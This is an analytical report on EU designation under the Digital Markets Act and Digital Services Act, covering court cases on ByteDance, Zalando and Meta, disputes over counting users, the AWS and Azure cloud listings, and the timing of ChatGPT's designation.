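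In its notification, ByteDance had also claimed that TikTok was a video-sharing platform rather than a social network and that it had not yet met the user thresholds for three years. It dropped both points in court. The user figures contradicted the second claim, since TikTok had more than 45 million users in the EU in both 2020 and 2021 and 125 million in 2022. ByteDance's remaining argument was that it was a newcomer challenging Meta and Google, and that the DMA aims to protect such firms from gatekeepers.

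ByteDance contested all three parts of the presumption. It disputed its impact in the EU by arguing that most of its market value came from China and that its European turnover was low. On 17 July 2024, the General Court held that ByteDance's high market value and large European audience together showed that it had financial backing and could earn more from its users in future.

On the gateway condition, ByteDance said that it had no wider group of products to tie people to TikTok, and that many TikTok users also used other platforms, which is called multi-homing. Multi-homing matters because a business that dislikes TikTok's terms can look for the same people elsewhere. The judges replied that TikTok had still grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU within a few years. Its users, especially young ones, also spent more time on it than on other social networks.

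ByteDance used the challenger argument mainly to contest the third condition, an entrenched and durable position. It noted that Meta and Google had responded to TikTok by launching their own short-video services, Reels and Shorts. Engadget's *TikTok will still be a 'gatekeeper' under the Digital Markets Act* quotes the court as accepting that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018. But the court found that TikTok had since strengthened its position despite those rival services.

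TikTok's rise supports ByteDance's case by showing that a newcomer could win tens of millions of users from established companies. But the condition is about whether another company could now do the same to TikTok. Two of the richest companies in the world had tried to copy its product and offered the copies to their existing users, yet TikTok kept growing. That is better evidence of a durable position than three years of user counts alone, though five years is a short history for predicting how long a social network will last.

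Relative size explains much of why the Commission designated TikTok but not Edge. In the Commission's figures, Edge had about a tenth of Chrome's page views, while TikTok had about half as many users as the largest social networks. The DMA sets no threshold for relative size, so a firm whose relative size falls between those two cannot easily predict what the Commission will decide.

### How much doubt is enough?

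ByteDance appealed in September 2024 to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which considers only whether the General Court made errors of law. Its Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges that hears the most important cases, heard the appeal on 12 May 2026. The General Court had required arguments that called the presumptions into question "with a high degree of plausibility". ByteDance argued that it needed only to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not prove it wrong, according to *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* (Crofts, 2026).

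The two sides also argued about multi-homing. Foo (2026), in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*, reports ByteDance's lawyer as saying that 70–80% of TikTok's users also used several other platforms. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok. Both could be right, because even if a business can reach 80% of TikTok's users elsewhere, it loses the other 20% when it leaves. That would be 25 million people if the share applied to all of TikTok's 125 million users in 2022.

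Courthouse News reports that ByteDance and the Commission also disagreed at the hearing about the law's broader purpose. ByteDance warned that the Commission was using a law meant for entrenched firms against companies still fighting for market share. The Commission answered that it had to act before a fast-growing platform became untouchable. This answer fits the wording of the DMA, which also covers firms that will foreseeably hold an entrenched position in the near future. But it means that a successful challenger can be regulated soon after it becomes large enough to qualify.

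On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed dismissing the appeal, in an opinion that advises the judges but does not bind them. Schrepel (2026) sets out the reasoning in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Biondi would keep the General Court's standard, which he reads as requiring "genuinely compelling" arguments with no easily identified weaknesses. A firm must also submit all its evidence with the notification and cannot add to it later in court.

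One part of the opinion would help firms. Under Article 3(5), the Commission "may" open an investigation when a firm presents strong enough arguments. Biondi reads this as forbidding the Commission to reject such arguments without investigating. The Commission could still accept a rebuttal at once, as it did with Gmail, but it could no longer admit that a firm had a strong case and then list the service without investigating.

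Schrepel finds the approach hard on companies. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission must prove that a firm abused a dominant position, and the firm can put new evidence before the General Court. The DMA reverses almost all of this. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it in only one, the ruling against ByteDance.

The comparison is fair, but the two procedures have different consequences. A firm that loses a competition case has broken the law and may have to pay a heavy fine, whereas a designated firm has done nothing wrong and receives a set of duties. The Commission therefore has less need to prove its case as thoroughly when it designates a firm. The number of cases also matters. The Commission listed 22 services in September 2023. If doubts had been enough to require an investigation, their owners could have demanded one for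 each service, and a team already running five would have had to run up to 27 at once.

The Court asked Biondi to address only part of the appeal, so the opinion does not cover some of ByteDance's arguments. The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. ByteDance has had to comply in the meantime. In February 2024 the General Court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and the main obligations took effect a month later.

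### Listing a service that misses the thresholds

For a service below the thresholds, the Commission has to justify designating the firm. Article 3(8) lists what it should consider, including the firm's size, the number of users and how hard it is for them to leave. The list also includes network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join, and advantages the firm gains from its data or other businesses. The Commission questions companies in the market, sends the firm its preliminary findings and lets it reply. The Commission aims to finish within twelve months, more than twice the time it allows for investigating a rebuttal.

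Opera wanted the Commission to apply the same factors to Edge. The General Court refused because Article 3(8) applies only to services that miss the thresholds. As PPC Land notes, the Commission's 2020 proposal used one set of criteria for services above and below the thresholds, and the court treated the change in the final law as deliberate. One unusual result is that the Commission considers a wider range of evidence about a service with 40 million users than about one with 50 million. That makes sense if the aim is speed, since a service above the thresholds is already presumed to qualify.

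iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, was the first service added to the list in this way. The Commission opened its investigation in September 2023 and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024, just under eight months later. iPadOS had eleven times as many business users as the threshold requires, but fewer than the required 45 million end users. The Commission found that the number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise. It also found that Apple's other products discouraged people from switching to another tablet, and that developers, particularly of games, needed to reach iPad owners.

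Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, missed the threshold because the Commission counted it separately from iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple wanted a similar division for its App Store, which has versions for different devices. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court rejected this in July 2026 because all the versions serve the same purpose of connecting developers with users. The qualitative route makes such divisions matter less, since the Commission can still list a service that falls short of a threshold because of how officials divided it.

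### The cloud companies that nobody could count

On 8 December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure became the first cloud providers on the list, although the DMA had covered cloud computing from the start.

Cloud companies sell mainly to organisations. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, cites a Bloomberg report that these enterprise contracts make individual users difficult to count. *The digital chessboard*, by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby group for smaller technology firms, calls the monthly count "almost meaningless" for cloud services because one contract can cover thousands of people.

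Even a more accurate count of users would not measure a cloud provider's power. At an event on the subject held by CGC (2026), a research centre at Spain's IE University, the discussion began with the fact that the law covers cloud services but no provider has ever been listed. The DMA is modelled on firms that stand between businesses and their customers, as app stores do. A cloud provider is more like a business's landlord, because its power comes from how expensive it would be for the business to move out.

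The Commission opened two investigations on 18 November 2025, with help from the Dutch competition authority, and sent its preliminary findings on 25 June 2026. For each condition, it had to find evidence to replace the usual number. The table draws on the Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) and its final announcement.

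| Condition | Usual measure | Evidence for AWS and Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | Turnover or market value, and presence in several member states | Both firms were already gatekeepers for other services, and their cloud businesses had significant turnover |
| Important gateway | Numbers of end users and business users | The two largest providers in the EU, with more capacity and investment than their competitors. Businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail rely on them to serve consumers, and technical features make switching difficult |
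| Entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met for three years | A leading market position for nearly two decades |

The evidence for a durable position is much stronger than the usual test requires. It was harder to prove that AWS and Azure are important gateways. The Commission reasoned that businesses use them to run the websites and apps through which they serve consumers. They do, but those consumers may never know which cloud they are using, whereas Amazon shoppers know they are on Amazon. This indirect link is an obvious point for Amazon to contest. If it is enough, the provider of almost any essential business tool could be called a gateway, although only the ten kinds of core platform service can be listed.

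The European Commission also counted artificial intelligence (AI) against the two companies, based on findings that a user count would not show. It found that their AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers chose a cloud provider. AI was increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the extra business within their own ecosystems.

Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that both companies objected. Amazon said that the designation was wrong on the facts and the law and that it would go to court. It warned that the decision could discourage investment in infrastructure, slow Europeans' access to cloud and AI services and raise their costs. These warnings concern the effects of regulation more than whether AWS is a gateway. They would be more relevant to the Commission's third investigation, still open, into whether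 the DMA's obligations suit cloud computing. Kirkwood notes that lawmakers wrote few of those obligations with cloud in mind.

Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud, which was growing faster than either of the designated services, and said that regulating two competitors but not the third could distort competition. Faisal puts worldwide market shares at 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud, so Azure trails AWS by seven points and Google Cloud trails Azure by the same amount. These shares alone do not justify designating only AWS and Azure.

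The Commission's reasons distinguish the two companies from Google to some extent, since they include the companies' size in the EU and their long-standing lead. But its findings about AI could also apply to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is already a gatekeeper for other services. Even if Microsoft is right about Google, that is a reason to investigate Google Cloud and does not show that Azure is on the list by mistake. The complaint does identify a real weakness of qualitative designation. The Commission chooses which firms to investigate, instead of applying a threshold to every firm that reaches it, so the firms it chooses can always ask why it did not choose their rivals.

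The SME Alliance suggested adapting the DMA's designation method to business customers instead. A test based on cloud revenue or contracts, for example, would treat all three companies alike, and the Commission would not have to investigate each one. The test would still be a proxy, because a provider whose customers can leave easily may earn as much as one whose customers are stuck. A revenue test would therefore also need a way for companies to rebut the result.

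### What the exceptions cost in time

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has neither exception. The Commission must list a platform with 46 million monthly users in the EU even if the provider can show that it is harmless, and cannot list one with 44 million even if it thinks the platform is dangerous. This saves time because the provider can dispute little except the user count, and the Commission does not have to study the market.

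Letting firms rebut designation under the DMA slows the process surprisingly little. The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments within the normal deadline. It took about five extra months only when a firm had a strong case, and each time it decided that the service did not belong on the list. Without the rebuttal, at least twelve services would have had gatekeeper obligations that the Commission itself considered unjustified. The high standard of proof keeps the delay small, though a firm with a good argument but poor evidence may end up on the list because of it.

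Going to court is a much slower way to correct a false inclusion. The General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace in June 2026 (Agence Europe, *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*, 2026), more than a year after the Commission had itself delisted the service.

Qualitative designation takes longer than a rebuttal, and most of the delay can come before the investigation opens. The DMA sets a target for finishing such an investigation but no deadline for starting one. The cloud investigations lasted almost thirteen months, slightly over the target. When the Commission opened them, the DMA had already applied for two and a half years, and AWS and Azure had been market leaders throughout that time. Their obligations will start in June 2027, more than four years after the DMA began to apply.

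All three services that the Commission has listed in this way belong to companies that were already gatekeepers. The Commission knew these companies well and could cite their status as evidence of a significant impact on the EU market. It has not yet used the procedure against a company that was not already a gatekeeper, for which it would have to establish that impact from scratch.

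## Who does the counting, and what happens when the count is disputed?

Nearly every entry on the two EU lists began with a number the company had produced itself. Companies know more about their users than any regulator does, but they have a reason to prefer whichever method gives the lowest figure. Even an honest company may be unable to count what the law requires. The European Commission publishes the figures for all services on its Digital Services Act (DSA) list, but notes that it does not necessarily accept the methods behind them.

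### Entries that are not plain headcounts

LinkedIn has two figures on that list, 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. They can't be added together, because the second counts visits, not people. Someone who opens twenty job adverts without logging in may account for twenty visits, and may also be counted in the first figure. But the DSA includes people who browse without logging in, so LinkedIn's true total is probably well above 45.2 million. The uncertainty would matter if the number of logged-in users fell to, say, 40 million, because LinkedIn would then need at least 5 million other people among its logged-out visitors to meet the threshold of 45 million. It seems likely to have that many, but the published figures do not prove it.

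Zalando also has two figures, 74.5 million for its retail business and 26.8 million for "third-party content". The first is far above the threshold and the second far below it, so whether Zalando belongs on the list depends on which figure is used.

The Commission lists Pornhub only as "above 45", without an exact figure, and explains in a footnote that it determined this itself. It also made its own finding for Stripchat, which it removed from the list in 2025 and now shows as "below 45". Such a finding is enough for designation, which depends only on whether a service meets the threshold, but outsiders cannot tell how close the service is to it. The Commission also lists Booking.com only as "above 45", and has reserved the right to enforce the company's duty to publish a count.

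The owners of all four pornography sites that the Commission has designated went to court. In *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* (2026), the law professor Garot lists the Pornhub and Stripchat cases as pending. The court had removed the XVideos and XNXX cases from its register in February of that year.

### Zalando and the shared product page

Zalando sells clothes and beauty products from its own stock and lets other sellers use its site through a "Partner Programme". The Commission designated it in April 2023 on the basis of more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them should count, a figure it calculated from the value of the partners' sales. The General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*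 (2025) summarises the reasons.

The judges agreed with Zalando that it is not an online platform when it sells its own goods, because it is not storing information for anyone else. Only the Partner Programme makes it a platform, so only people who have seen information from the partners count as users. But when Zalando and a partner sold the same product, the site showed a single page with the same photographs and description for both. Shoppers found out who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. Zalando therefore could not tell which visitors had seen a partner's information, and the judges allowed the Commission to assume that all 83 million had.

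Sales are a poor guide to what people have seen. Suppose that partners supply a third of the products on a site and a visitor looks at ten of them at random. The chance that none of the ten comes from a partner is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. Nearly every regular visitor would see partners' goods, even though partners made only a third of the sales. Still, the figure of 83 million is probably too high, since some people will have looked at one or two of Zalando's own products and left. The court did not need the exact number, because it decided that a company that cannot separate its users bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

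WhatsApp is on the list only because of its "Channels" feature. Separate figures are available for Channels, so WhatsApp's entry of 51.7 million covers only that feature's users in the first half of 2025, according to the news site PYMNTS, which cites Reuters.

Zalando also complained that the term "active recipient" was so vague that every platform could count differently. According to Garot, the court read the term as broadly as the Commission's guidance does, so a provider must count even people who refuse cookies. It may leave out accidental visits, and the court noted that the minimum length of a visit can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. A shop that ignores visits shorter than 45 seconds will therefore still report fewer users than a similar shop that counts from the third second.

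The judges accepted that some platforms might overestimate their users. They did not think this mattered for designation, which depends on passing a threshold and not on the exact number, whereas underestimates would defeat the purpose of the law. Their reasoning holds for a platform that has 100 million users and reports 130 million, but one that has 40 million and reports 46 million would be designated by mistake. In Zalando's case, two estimates fell on opposite sides of the threshold, so the choice of method decided the outcome.

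MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists the six grounds of Zalando's pending appeal, including claims that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof.

### Why Meta and TikTok won their fee cases

The DSA also requires listed services to pay an annual fee for their own supervision, proportionate to each service's average monthly users. For the 2023 fees, the Commission applied one method to every service, using data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, instead of the companies' own figures. It explained that the companies had counted in different ways, that some claimed confidentiality, and that it had too little time to make their numbers comparable.

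TikTok and Meta challenged their fees. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures companies had reported and asked for more information if it doubted them. The EU General Court rejected this argument in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The fee rules allow the Commission to use the same sources as for designation, including any other information it has, and do not rank those sources. The court also thought a common method was a sensible way to treat companies equally, since a fee depends on each service's size relative to the others.

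An error can therefore be harmless for fees but serious for designation. If the Commission's method overstated every service's users by 20%, each service would still have the same share of the total. But a service with 40 million users would appear to have 48 million, and the Commission would designate it.

The companies won because the Commission had set out its method in an annex to each company's fee decision. The judges held that the method belonged in a delegated act, a set of general rules that the Commission adopts to fill in the details of a law. A delegated act would have required the Commission to consult experts from the member states first, and would have let the European Parliament or the Council object before it took effect.

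The Commission replied that a detailed method in a delegated act would be "counter-productive", because it might have to update the method every year. The judges rejected this argument. The DSA's recitals give changes in markets and technology as the reason for letting the Commission adopt such acts. The judges required only "sufficiently detailed elements" of the method, not every detail.

On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the fee decisions but kept them in force temporarily, so the Commission did not have to refund the money at once. The judges did not examine TikTok's complaint that the method treated platforms unequally. Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the rulings leave open whether it is fair to measure users with third-party data.

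### Is there a binding method now?

No binding method for counting users appears to exist as of early December 2026. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had made work on one a lower priority by February. Companies still have only the non-binding guidance from 2023.

The court gave the Commission up to twelve months to comply, starting when the judgment becomes final. The Commission has appealed both rulings, as MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports, so that period will not start while the appeals are pending. Meta has also challenged its 2025 fee in court, according to MLex's *Meta goes to EU court again to contest Digital Services Act*.

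The fee rulings may eventually settle how users are counted for designation too. Under Article 33(3), the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on counting users for that purpose. Garot argues that the court has in effect made this an obligation, because it held that the number of users must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. She credits the law professor Martin Husovec with noticing the irony that the Commission's original proposal would have made the act compulsory, while the final law made it optional. The judges ruled only on fees, so Garot's conclusion goes further than theirs. Still, once the Commission had a binding method for fees, it would find it hard to justify using a different one for designation.

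### Can Messenger count people who also use Facebook?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has had an annex on how to count users from the start, so disputes under it have been about how to apply the rules. When Meta notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, it described Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Marketplace and several other features as one social network. The Commission disagreed and listed Messenger and Marketplace as separate services. Meta contested both listings, and the EU General Court upheld Messenger's but annulled Marketplace's in *Meta Platforms v Commission* (2026).

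Meta said that Messenger was just Facebook's chat function. The judges pointed out that most Messenger users reach it through its own mobile app, and that Meta had presented it to investors as a separate service. The annex also requires a firm to treat services from different legal categories as distinct, even if it offers them together.

Meta then argued that the Commission should have counted only the people who used Messenger separately from Facebook, because the DMA requires each listed service to be an important gateway "individually". Counting the rest, Meta said, meant counting them twice.

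The judges relied on the annex, under which anyone who takes part in a conversation on a messaging service during a month counts as a user for that month. The same person can be an active user of several services. Leaving out people who also have Facebook accounts would understate Messenger's reach, which is what the count is supposed to measure. Double counting would be a stronger objection if the Commission had added Facebook's and Messenger's users together, but it compared each service with the threshold separately.

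Meta warned that this approach would discourage firms from turning a feature into a standalone product, because the product might then need its own listing. The judges replied that the effect on innovation is not a criterion for designation.

The number of businesses using Messenger was much less certain. Meta complained that the Commission had relied on data from a single week in 2020, but Meta had supplied those data, extrapolated them to cover 2020 to 2022 at the Commission's request, and offered no better estimate. The judges held that the firm is primarily responsible for producing the best possible figure, although the Commission can demand whatever information it needs. One week is a weak basis for estimating three years, but this hardly mattered here because the threshold is 10,000 and the number of businesses was in the millions, according to the public version of the judgment, which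 omits the confidential exact figure.

Meta also tried to rebut the presumption that Messenger was an important gateway. It said that Messenger carried no more than 5% of communications between businesses and consumers, but the judges found that it had not explained why the method behind this figure was suitable. Meta also said that 73% of people used more than one messaging service. The judges did not accept this as evidence for the whole EU because the figure came from Germany in 2021. They also distinguished Messenger from email, which can reach customers of any provider. Throughout, they applied the standard of a "high degree of plausibility", which ByteDance is contesting before the Court of Justice.

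### Marketplace and the change of 31 July

Facebook Marketplace lets people advertise things for sale. To list it as an intermediation service, the Commission had to show that businesses used it to sell to consumers. Many businesses did so through personal profiles, and Meta had no official label for them. The Commission therefore adapted a measure Meta had used internally and counted "power sellers", meaning users who had posted at least 28 listings in some month of the year, with at least 80% of them in the same category. By this measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, over ten times the threshold.

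Meta then barred users, from 31 July 2023, from posting more than 20 listings a month in any one category, or more than 5 for vehicles, car parts or property. A power seller needed at least 23 listings in one category (80% of 28, rounded up). The new limits made that impossible, so the number of business users fell to zero by the Commission's own measure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2023 | Meta stops businesses in France and Germany from listing vehicles and property through their Facebook business pages |
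| 3 July 2023 | Meta notifies the Commission and announces the limits on listings |
| 31 July 2023 | The limits take effect |
| 3 August 2023 | Meta tells the Commission that they are in force |
| 5 September 2023 | The Commission lists Marketplace |
| December 2023 and January 2024 | Meta introduces further measures |
| 7 March 2024 | Deadline for Marketplace to comply with the main obligations |
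| 23 April 2025 | The Commission removes Marketplace from the list |
| 3 June 2026 | The General Court annuls the original listing |

The Commission wrote in its decision that it had to consider information from the three financial years before designation, and that the changes made in 2023 therefore had no bearing on the result. The judges held that it had confused two questions. It should use the three years of data to decide whether a service met the user thresholds, but it should decide what kind of service it is, and so whether the DMA covers it at all, from the facts on the day of the decision. The Commission gave up its original position at the hearing. The judges noted that the Commission's own procedural rules require a firm to report any material change while a notification is under review, which would make little sense if the Commission could ignore those changes.

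This mistake would not have been enough to annul the listing if the Commission had examined the new limits anyway, but it devoted only a few vague lines to them. It called them "future limitations", although Meta had told it a month earlier that they were in force. The Commission also said that people posting 20 furniture listings a month "could still be considered business users", but did not say when they would be or how many of them there were.

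The Commission made better arguments in court. It said that twenty listings a month is 240 a year and that a single listing can offer many copies of the same item, so a small furniture dealer could easily carry on business within those limits. But these arguments came too late because they were not in the decision. The judges found only that the Commission had failed to explain why it thought businesses were still on Marketplace, not that they had left. If the decision had included a page of evidence about sellers in August 2023, Marketplace might well have stayed on the list.

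The Commission had already removed Marketplace from the list by then. It found that the service had fallen below 10,000 business users after Meta's further measures, and did not decide whether Marketplace was still an intermediation service. The removal took effect only from 23 April 2025, after Meta had been under the obligations for more than thirteen months. The judges let Meta continue with the case because an annulment would cancel the listing from the beginning, and so cover those months. An annulment can also support a claim for damages.

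### What a late change can achieve

Meta's limits took effect 28 days after its notification and 36 days before the decision. Any firm that expects to be listed could try the same thing. Although it cannot alter its user numbers for the past three years, it can change the product so that, on the day of the decision, the service arguably no longer belongs to any category in the law. The regulator then has only a few weeks, and little data from after the change, to work out what the change has done.

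A regulator doesn't have to take the firm's word that a service has left its category. The judges agreed that a purely formal change to the terms of use is not normally enough to take it out. But the regulator has to examine the change and explain its conclusion in the decision. It could ask for daily figures from the first weeks after the change, or sample active sellers to see how many had simply reduced their listings to the new maximum. The Commission included three screenshots of businesses selling on Marketplace, at least two of them from after 31 July. The judges found that these did not explain why the service still met the definition.

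The case also shows the danger of relying on one proxy. A measure that defines a business by 28 listings can't identify any once the firm allows only 20 per seller, even if some sellers are still businesses. A second measure, such as how often someone sells new goods in several sizes, might have shown whether the dealers were still active.

The outcome can also be seen more favourably. If Meta really had driven businesses off Marketplace by 2025, few businesses depended on it any longer, and the DMA had less reason to regulate it. The loss fell on the small traders who used to sell there. The Commission can also list a service again if the businesses return, though it would have to repeat much of the work.

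### Checking a number that the firm supplies

Laws that identify AI developers by training compute also depend on a figure from the developer's own records. The EU disputes suggest what a regulator needs in order to check such a figure.

Counting needs a published method that settles the likely disagreements in advance. For the DSA, these include how long a visit must last, how to treat people who are not logged in, and what to do when regulated and unregulated parts of a service share a page. The method must also have the right legal form, since the Commission lost the fee cases because it had put its method in an annex. Publishing the method makes it easier for firms to design products that fall just below the threshold, so the regulator should be able to look beyond the method when a firm changes its product shortly before a decision.

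The power to demand data is useful only if the data exist. Zalando could not say who had seen its partners' products, and Meta had only one week of figures for Messenger's business users. A regulator that tells firms early on what to record, and in what categories, will not have to rely on extrapolations later.

The regulator can use its own estimates to spot reported numbers that look wrong, but how far it can rely on an estimate depends on the distance from the threshold. If an outside estimate may be wrong by 20% of the true figure in either direction, an estimate of 60 million means the service has at least 50 million users and belongs on the DSA list. An estimate of 50 million could mean anything from about 42 million to 62 million, a range that includes numbers on both sides of the threshold. In that case the regulator should use the estimate as a reason to ask for the company's records,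 not as the basis for a listing.

Penalties give firms a reason to answer accurately, but the Commission must show intent or negligence to fine a firm for a misleading notification under the DMA. The approach in Zalando's case avoids that difficulty by counting all users when a company cannot separate those who count from those who don't, which gives the company a strong reason to keep better records. This worked because a total of 83 million users was available. If a company reports nothing, the regulator needs a credible estimate of its own before it can make the assumption least favourable to the company.

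## How quickly do the lists catch up with the market?

The European Commission put 19 services on its Digital Services Act (DSA) list in April 2023. By the end of August 2026 it had added ten and removed one, leaving 28. The gatekeeper list under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) began with 22 services in September 2023 and had 23 in April 2026, after two additions and one removal. The table combines the Commission's record of DSA decisions with a history of the gatekeeper list from a staff paper published by the Council of the EU. The last row adds the cloud services that the Commission listed in December.

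| Date | List | Change | Services on that list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | DSA | First designations | 19 |
| September 2023 | DMA | First designations, covering six firms | 22 |
| 20 December 2023 | DSA | Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos added | 22 |
| 26 April 2024 | DSA | Shein added | 23 |
| 29 April 2024 | DMA | iPadOS added | 23 |
| 13 May 2024 | DMA | Booking.com added | 24 |
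| 31 May 2024 | DSA | Temu added | 24 |
| 10 July 2024 | DSA | XNXX added | 25 |
| 23 April 2025 | DMA | Facebook Marketplace removed | 23 |
| 27 May 2025 | DSA | Stripchat removed | 24 |
| 26 January 2026 | DSA | WhatsApp added | 25 |
| 31 August 2026 | DSA | ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox added | 28 |
| 8 December 2026 | DMA | Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure added | 25 |

The Commission has added about three services a year to the DSA list, though it added none in the eighteen months after July 2024. The date a service was listed does not show when it passed the size threshold. For example, the Commission added Pornhub and Stripchat eight months after the first group, but they may have passed the threshold long before.

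A list can be up to date even if it rarely changes. The gatekeeper list has changed little, partly because firms have successfully argued to stay off it. After the first round, at least six more services met the DMA's numerical thresholds, but the Commission accepted rebuttals for five and listed only Booking.com.

Some of the newest DSA entries could soon drop off the list. PPC Land (2026) notes that Roblox has 46.6 million EU users, only 1.6 million above the threshold. If it lost 4% of them and stayed at that level for a year, the Commission would have to remove it. PPC Land also found that the Commission's press release named the Irish regulator as Reddit's national supervisor, while the list named the Dutch one, and still did on 6 November. Reddit's duties are the same either way, but a user with a complaint would want to know which regulator is responsible.

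### The review due in September 2026

The first three-yearly reviews, covering six gatekeepers, were due by September 2026. In April, Commission staff wrote in the paper published by the Council of the EU that these reviews would take place during the year. They named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but left out ByteDance without giving a reason, although it had joined the list on the same day as the other five.

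The Commission does not appear to have published a result for any of the six by early December. It may have found nothing to change, or it may be late. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the DMA requires a new decision only if the facts behind the old one have changed. A late review does limited harm, since the obligations continue in the meantime and a firm can ask for a service to be removed, as Meta did for Marketplace.

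The Commission did meet the deadline for its review of the law itself. It says the review was due by 3 May 2026 and that it delivered the report on 28 April.

### ChatGPT's twenty months

Designation lag includes the wait for the next published user count, the time the authority takes to decide, and the time the company has to comply. Under the DSA, only the time to comply has a fixed length.

ChatGPT is the best case for measuring this lag because its public user numbers run from well below the threshold to far above it. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT search, which looks things up on the web.

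| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The two earliest figures appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. OpenAI had published the figure of 120.4 million by 22 October 2025, as reported in Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) dates the next figure to 27 April 2026. The latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

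ChatGPT probably met the 45 million threshold in the first half of April 2025. Its six-month average was 3.7 million short of that in March and had risen to 120.4 million by the end of September. If the average rose in a straight line, it gained about 13.2 million a month and reached 45 million around 9 April. If it grew by a constant percentage, it reached 45 million around 15 April.

The count that proved it came out a little over six months later. The Commission then took ten months to designate ChatGPT, on 31 August 2026, and the special duties begin around the end of December. The whole lag is 20 to 21 months, during which the number of users more than quadrupled.

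Half of the lag was the time the Commission took to decide. It made its first 19 designations 67 days after the counts were due. If it had decided on ChatGPT as quickly, the duties would have started at the end of April 2026, eight months earlier.

The Commission could also have shortened the wait for the count. The figure for March 2025 was nearly four times the previous one and just below the threshold, and the DSA's recitals suggest more frequent counts for services growing this way. Assuming straight-line growth, the average for the six months to June 2025 was already about 81 million, so a request in July could have shown that ChatGPT was over the threshold three months sooner. The Commission's record of its main actions on ChatGPT begins with the designation and includes no such request.

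For most of those ten months, the Commission said publicly that it was still looking at the figures. GDN Online quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could fall under the DSA but needed assessment on a "case-by-case basis". PYMNTS reported in mid-April 2026 that the assessment was continuing, and Brandstätter reported the same two weeks later. The law firm Slaughter and May describes a continuing debate over whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine, since lawmakers wrote the DSA before such assistants were widespread.

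That debate probably explains only part of the delay. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024. The stricter regime uses the same definition of a search engine, so the main question left was how many users ChatGPT had, and OpenAI had published that number. The Commission may have spent the time preparing a decision that would survive a court challenge. It had not released the text by early November, so its detailed reasons were not public.

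In August 2026, while the Commission was still deliberating, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to European users of the free version and the cheaper "Go" subscription, as PPC Land reports. Very large services must keep a public archive of their advertisements, but ChatGPT does not have to until its special duties begin. Researchers therefore have no right to an archive showing who advertised to whom in the first four months.

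Enforcement takes longer still. The Commission put the marketplace Temu on the list on 31 May 2024 and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. Temu's special duties had applied for about twenty months by then.

### WhatsApp's entry and Stripchat's exit

The Commission listed WhatsApp sooner after the relevant count. Channels, WhatsApp's feature for sending updates to a broad audience, averaged 51.7 million EU users in the first half of 2025. The Commission announced the designation on 26 January 2026, just under seven months after that period ended. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) gives Meta until mid-May to comply, so the lag between passing the threshold and having to comply was at least ten and a half months. It was longer if Channels had already passed 45 million users before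 the first half of 2025. Companies have four months from notification to comply, so the Commission presumably notified Meta some days before it announced the decision.

WhatsApp also raised a simpler legal question. The Commission called it a hybrid service, made up of private messaging, which the DSA excludes from its definition of a platform, and Channels, which the definition covers. Channels is a feed of public updates, which is close to what lawmakers had in mind for online platforms, while an AI system that writes its own answers is much further from the usual idea of a search engine.

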